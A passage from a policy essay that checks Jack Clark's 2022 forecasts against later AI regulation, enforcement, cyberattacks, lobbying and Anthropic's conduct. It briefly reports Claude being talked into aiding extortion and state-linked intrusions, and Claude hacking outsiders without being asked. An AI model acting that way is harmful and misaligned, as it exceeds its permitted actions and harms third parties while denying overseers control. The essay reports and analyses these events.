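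The European Union has instead put its powers in a statute, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand information and, unlike the British institute, insist on testing a model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

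In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Thierer had opposed, and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a licence or a government test before release. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million, so most of the pressure to comply has to come from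 publicity.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI policy newsletter Transformer described three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement similar to one Clark imagined in 2023 and argued against in 2024. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

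The main dispute in Congress has often been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call reported that in June Obernolte and Trahan were working on a draft that would have preempted many state AI laws. The three December proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. This makes them more attractive to anyone who wants strict rules, but perhaps harder to pass, since many companies most want a single set of national rules from Congress.

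The federal government instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported its first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to choose their auditors before anyone has fully settled what those auditors should check. Clark had seen the lack of public money for audits as an obstacle. The Accord avoids it by having the companies hire the auditors, which raises doubt about how independent the auditors will be.

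Thierer's forecast looks accurate for Washington. He expected Congress to fail to legislate and soft law to fill the gap. The Accord, the testing agreements with the Commerce Department and Britain's arrangements with the companies all fit that description. He was also right that official power would back voluntary schemes, though he had in mind consumer protection and product recalls. White House pressure over individual releases is much more intervention than he wanted. The EU Act and the two state laws don't fit his forecast, because they are hard law aimed at frontier AI. They do borrow from soft law, as when California lets each developer write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it.

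It has also become less clear which requirements for AI developers are voluntary and which are binding. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. Three days before the story appeared, his AI task force had announced that developers "must report security incidents". No act of Congress imposes such a general duty on AI developers.

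### Whether they can enforce a rule

Clark complained of rules that no existing test could enforce, and gave fairness as his example. New York City had passed such a rule, Local Law 144, nine months earlier. It covers software that scores or screens people for jobs. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two postponements.

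The audit is based on the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the software picks 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate from the data, but it doesn't measure fairness very well because it doesn't account for whether the software chose the right people. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to a perfect 1. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

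In practice, few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The city's rules apply only where the software replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided the law doesn't apply, or uses no such software.

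The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. The low number is unsurprising, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32.

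The case supports Clark's conclusion more than his reasoning. He blamed missing technology, and no test could in fact have shown the city whether a hiring program was fair. But the law failed at an earlier stage, because the city had no list of who used the software and no good way to find out, and its officials missed problems that other officials could see in the same companies. Better science would have done little to fix these problems, though a register of users and a few trained inspectors might have helped a good deal.

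Clark's reasoning fits the EU better. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. One reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply. Legislators had imposed a duty first and left the measurement for later, as Clark said legislators do.

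The newer frontier rules require less measurement. Officials can estimate how much computing went into a model, which is roughly what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, and they can check whether a company published a framework or reported an incident on time. They can't tell from this whether the model is safe. But they can enforce the rules, and a company that has promised a test in writing has to explain why if it skips it.

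### China and synthetic media

Clark wrote that China was "surprisingly good at regulating things around, say, synthetic media", meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. China's main rules were still a draft at the time. The final version, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis*, took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify who their users are, label synthetic content that could mislead the public, and tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they alter. Measures from September 2025 also require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, and make platforms check uploads for the hidden label. The EU's nearest equivalent was due to apply from August 2026, more than three years after China's first rules.

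So Clark was right that China was ahead in writing rules. It is harder to say whether the rules work. The authorities announce how many accounts they have punished and how many posts they have removed, which shows that they enforce the labelling duty but not what share of synthetic content carries a label. The 2025 measures also have a large exception. A provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility, as long as the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A screenshot of an image also lacks the hidden label.

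China also began with advantages that Clark's comparison leaves out. Its platforms already had to check identities and filter posts for the state, so labelling was a modest addition to a large censorship system. Western governments mostly lack such a system and have good reasons not to want one. Labelling is also much easier to require than safety, because nobody has to predict what a model will be able to do.

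### The malware forecast

Clark also predicted that AI that writes code, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the profits from ransomware would together make malware "extremely bad". He thought this was "probably 1-2 years away", or between August 2023 and August 2024. By the end of that period, security researchers had found malicious scripts that a chatbot had apparently written, but the scripts did nothing that human criminals couldn't already do.

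The more serious cases came in 2025. In July Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that queried a freely available Chinese language model for commands and ran them. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a campaign against about 30 targets by a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state. Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

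Clark's date was therefore about a year too early, the same kind of error he later admitted making about GPT-2. He was also only partly right about how it would happen. He had based his date on how long open-source developers would take to copy private models. LAMEHUG used an open model, but the two larger operations didn't have to wait for a copy because they ran on Claude, a private model that the attackers had talked into helping.

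Even so, the copies are now coming quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that held for Mythos, a downloadable model of similar skill would have been due in about October or November 2026. In the hearing that Byrne transcribed, the prime minister told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The timing fits that estimate, but he gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims and officials getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Together with the cases from 2025, the rise is still enough to say that Clark's forecast has come true in substance.

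Governments have responded very differently. Britain's latest budget committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). A bill before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government departments, although one had just suffered an attack that investigators suspected AI tools had enabled.

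The United States has cut staff at its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power, water and other essential systems. In August, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the agency had lost nearly 1,000 people, close to a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. Its acting director planned to hire about 300.

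## Whether AI policy work is as Clark described it

Clark wrote that much policy work at big technology companies was meant to direct officials' attention rather than inform them. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the work happens in private meetings. In the United States, companies must report each quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying, which subjects they lobbied on, and which parts of government they contacted. Political committees must report what they spend on elections. These public records indicate the scale of a company's effort, but not what its lobbyists said or whether it was true.

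Leaked documents are better evidence of how candid companies are, as are cases where a company told officials one thing and later said another. Few such cases are public, and most of the recent ones concern Anthropic, probably because safety advocates expect more of it than of its rivals. There is therefore a good deal of evidence about Clark's own company, but much less about the teams he was criticising in 2022.

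### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying that year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that this was more than any other company spent in any industry, though Meta also lobbies on social media and many other issues.

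The companies that specialise in frontier models spent almost nothing on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials. Meta is still far ahead, having spent $7.1 million in the first three months of the year, according to Fortune (2026). But the newer companies' budgets keep growing. In the third quarter, OpenAI,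 Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

This fits Clark's remark that companies shape policy because they can pay people to turn up at meetings all the time. A company spending $2 million a quarter can send someone to most of the meetings it cares about, and few volunteer groups can. It is harder to show that turning up changes decisions. The best example is Nvidia, which increased its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million. The White House then reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, as Nvidia wanted. But Nvidia's chief executive also spoke to President Trump directly, so outsiders can't tell how much the lobbyists contributed.

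Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite. It outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and the money bought it access to officials, but it was on much worse terms with the administration. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, described the company as dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. In August, Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, to manage its relations with governments.

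### The 2026 midterms

AI money also went into elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

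*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC. The condition limits what the company's gift can pay for directly, but the gift may free up other donations for campaigning.

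The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not prevent a supporter of regulation from winning.

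After that the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network also lost, though 2026 was a bad year for many Republicans and AI money may have had little to do with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

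These defeats don't refute Clark, because he was writing about people who attend dull meetings for years, where voters rarely notice them. The super PACs did badly in the part of politics that voters watch most closely. The contest does complicate his picture, because AI companies no longer all want the same thing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was untrue of the Bores race. Even so, much of the money on both sides came from people who own, run or invest in AI companies, which is close to what Clark meant when he called AI policy anti-democratic.

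Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Clark's own company

Critics accuse Anthropic, which Clark co-founded and has a financial stake in, of several things that he accused other companies of in 2022. One complaint is about Clark's own answer to Senator Cory Booker, who asked him an open-ended question about his priorities for AI policy at a Washington forum in May 2024. Clark said the country needed tests to keep companies from releasing technology that could help a hostile state or group do serious harm. He thought it could otherwise rely mostly on existing law, and he said the greatest risk was America failing to use AI. People worried about AI safety pointed out that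 he had not mentioned AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or the possibility of AI killing everyone. One of them concluded that he either cared little about such risks or was not being frank.

A kinder explanation is that Clark may have been following his own advice from the thread, where he wrote that officials ignore people who talk about safety without acknowledging that nations are competing. But a senator who had asked an open question did not hear what many of Clark's colleagues feared most. Clark came closest to answering this objection in 2025, when he wrote in his newsletter that officials might stop listening if he dramatised a danger and it failed to appear.

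David Sacks made almost the opposite complaint in attacking Clark's October 2025 speech, accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of stirring up state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei answered with a blog post about how much the company had cooperated with the Trump administration. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had just supported, is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. Its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic more than any start-up.

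Safety advocates had the opposite worry, that SB 53 required too little. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had first asked for modest transparency laws like this one. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have forced companies to do pointless work and still missed the real dangers, whereas transparency laws would give legislators the evidence to write stricter rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for such rules, and he called for a system like aircraft regulation, in which outsiders must test models and the government can block unsafe ones.

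The argument for learning first is reasonable, but it conflicts with another part of the essay. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. If so, a company that waits for clear evidence before asking for a strict law will probably get one too late. He partly concedes this when he says policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

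In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, and dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In a footnote to the essay he wrote that a company following a rigid list of requirements could devote 95% of its effort to ones that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. This is a good argument against long checklists but a weaker one against a promise to stop, since a company can promise not to go ahead without good evidence of safety and still leave open what that evidence will be.

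### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, which allowed the clearest comparison between what the company said in public and in private. A spokesperson said the bill set out proposals that Anthropic had advocated since June. Like Amodei's essay, it combined outside testing with a government power to block models, but it made that power much harder to use.

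Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed "unacceptable risks" in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. Anthropic's draft bill allowed this only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so automated research alone was no longer grounds for blocking a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explained that a judge in Washington would decide. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

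Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models even harder to stop. That is plausible, because the White House had been delaying releases by informal request, and companies could have refused by pointing to a statute that set a high bar for intervention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden some state laws. Bores also criticised the bill, although an Anthropic-backed network had tried to get him elected.

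There is a fair case for involving a court. Amodei asked in his essay for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a company on a Pentagon blacklist has reason to want it. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Testers who cannot yet prove that a powerful model is safe will often be unable to prove that disaster is close. Clark had complained in 2022 that legislators were writing rules that no existing test could enforce, and his own company had now drafted such a rule.

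Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei went further a few days later and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who had published nine complaints about the company.

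He said the same about a letter to Congress on Calvin's list. Claude had hacked outsiders without anyone asking it to, and Anthropic told legislators that the incidents were best explained by a faulty set-up and were not evidence of "misaligned goals". The company later retreated from this account. Of everything on the list, the letter comes closest to the behaviour Clark described in 2022, because legislators depended on Anthropic for the facts and got a reassuring version of them. It may have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic corrected it, but legislators could not easily have found it themselves.

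On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and they cited the dropped commitments to pause.

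Amodei had answered this accusation in his reply to Calvin. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including delaying the release of Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and backing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

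The list is evidence that the company will make some sacrifices. But the strategy can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead, including huge purchases of computing power and the use of Claude to speed up AI research, both on Calvin's list. A promise to stop under stated conditions was one of the few things that would have let outsiders tell a careful leader from an ordinary competitor.

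### Being "wildly specific"

Clark's example of a proposal that lacked detail was a "CERN for AI", and Europeans have since produced a detailed version and a modest one. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for such a laboratory that covered its legal form, governance and membership, and estimated its cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. No government has paid for it. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a "virtual institute" that connects existing AI researchers, with €107 million for a pilot. People also called RAISE a CERN for AI.

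The think tank had answered most of the questions Clark asked in the thread and still got nothing. It was less clear what RAISE would become, but the Commission already owned it and could pay for it from Horizon Europe, the EU's existing research programme. RAISE was also nearly 300 times cheaper. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for giant AI computing centres in the same year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that Clark's advice is incomplete. An outsider can propose which agency should own a project and which budget should pay for it, but somebody inside the government has to agree.

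### The "random number generator"

Clark also thought that a chance event could harden a politician's opinion and wreck years of work. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a good test, since it changed what the EU was doing and its timing had nothing to do with the EU. OpenAI's staff thought of it as a low-key research preview, built on a model not much better than one already on sale, and its popularity surprised them.

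The Commission's proposed AI Act, then a year and a half old, sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use. A week after ChatGPT appeared, the member states agreed on a position that left most of the details about such systems to be decided later. Over the next six months, millions of people tried the chatbot, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of the underlying models. The final Act kept a version of those duties.

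Clark was right that one event could move a government further than years of argument. He was wrong that politicians would then settle on an opinion and stop there. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, and the negotiators compromised. The event didn't wreck the earlier work either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had been asking the EU to cover general-purpose systems since 2021, and national officials had been drafting clauses on them for about a year, so legislators had proposals to work from when they suddenly wanted such rules. That supports Clark's belief in turning up for years more than his belief that policy is random.
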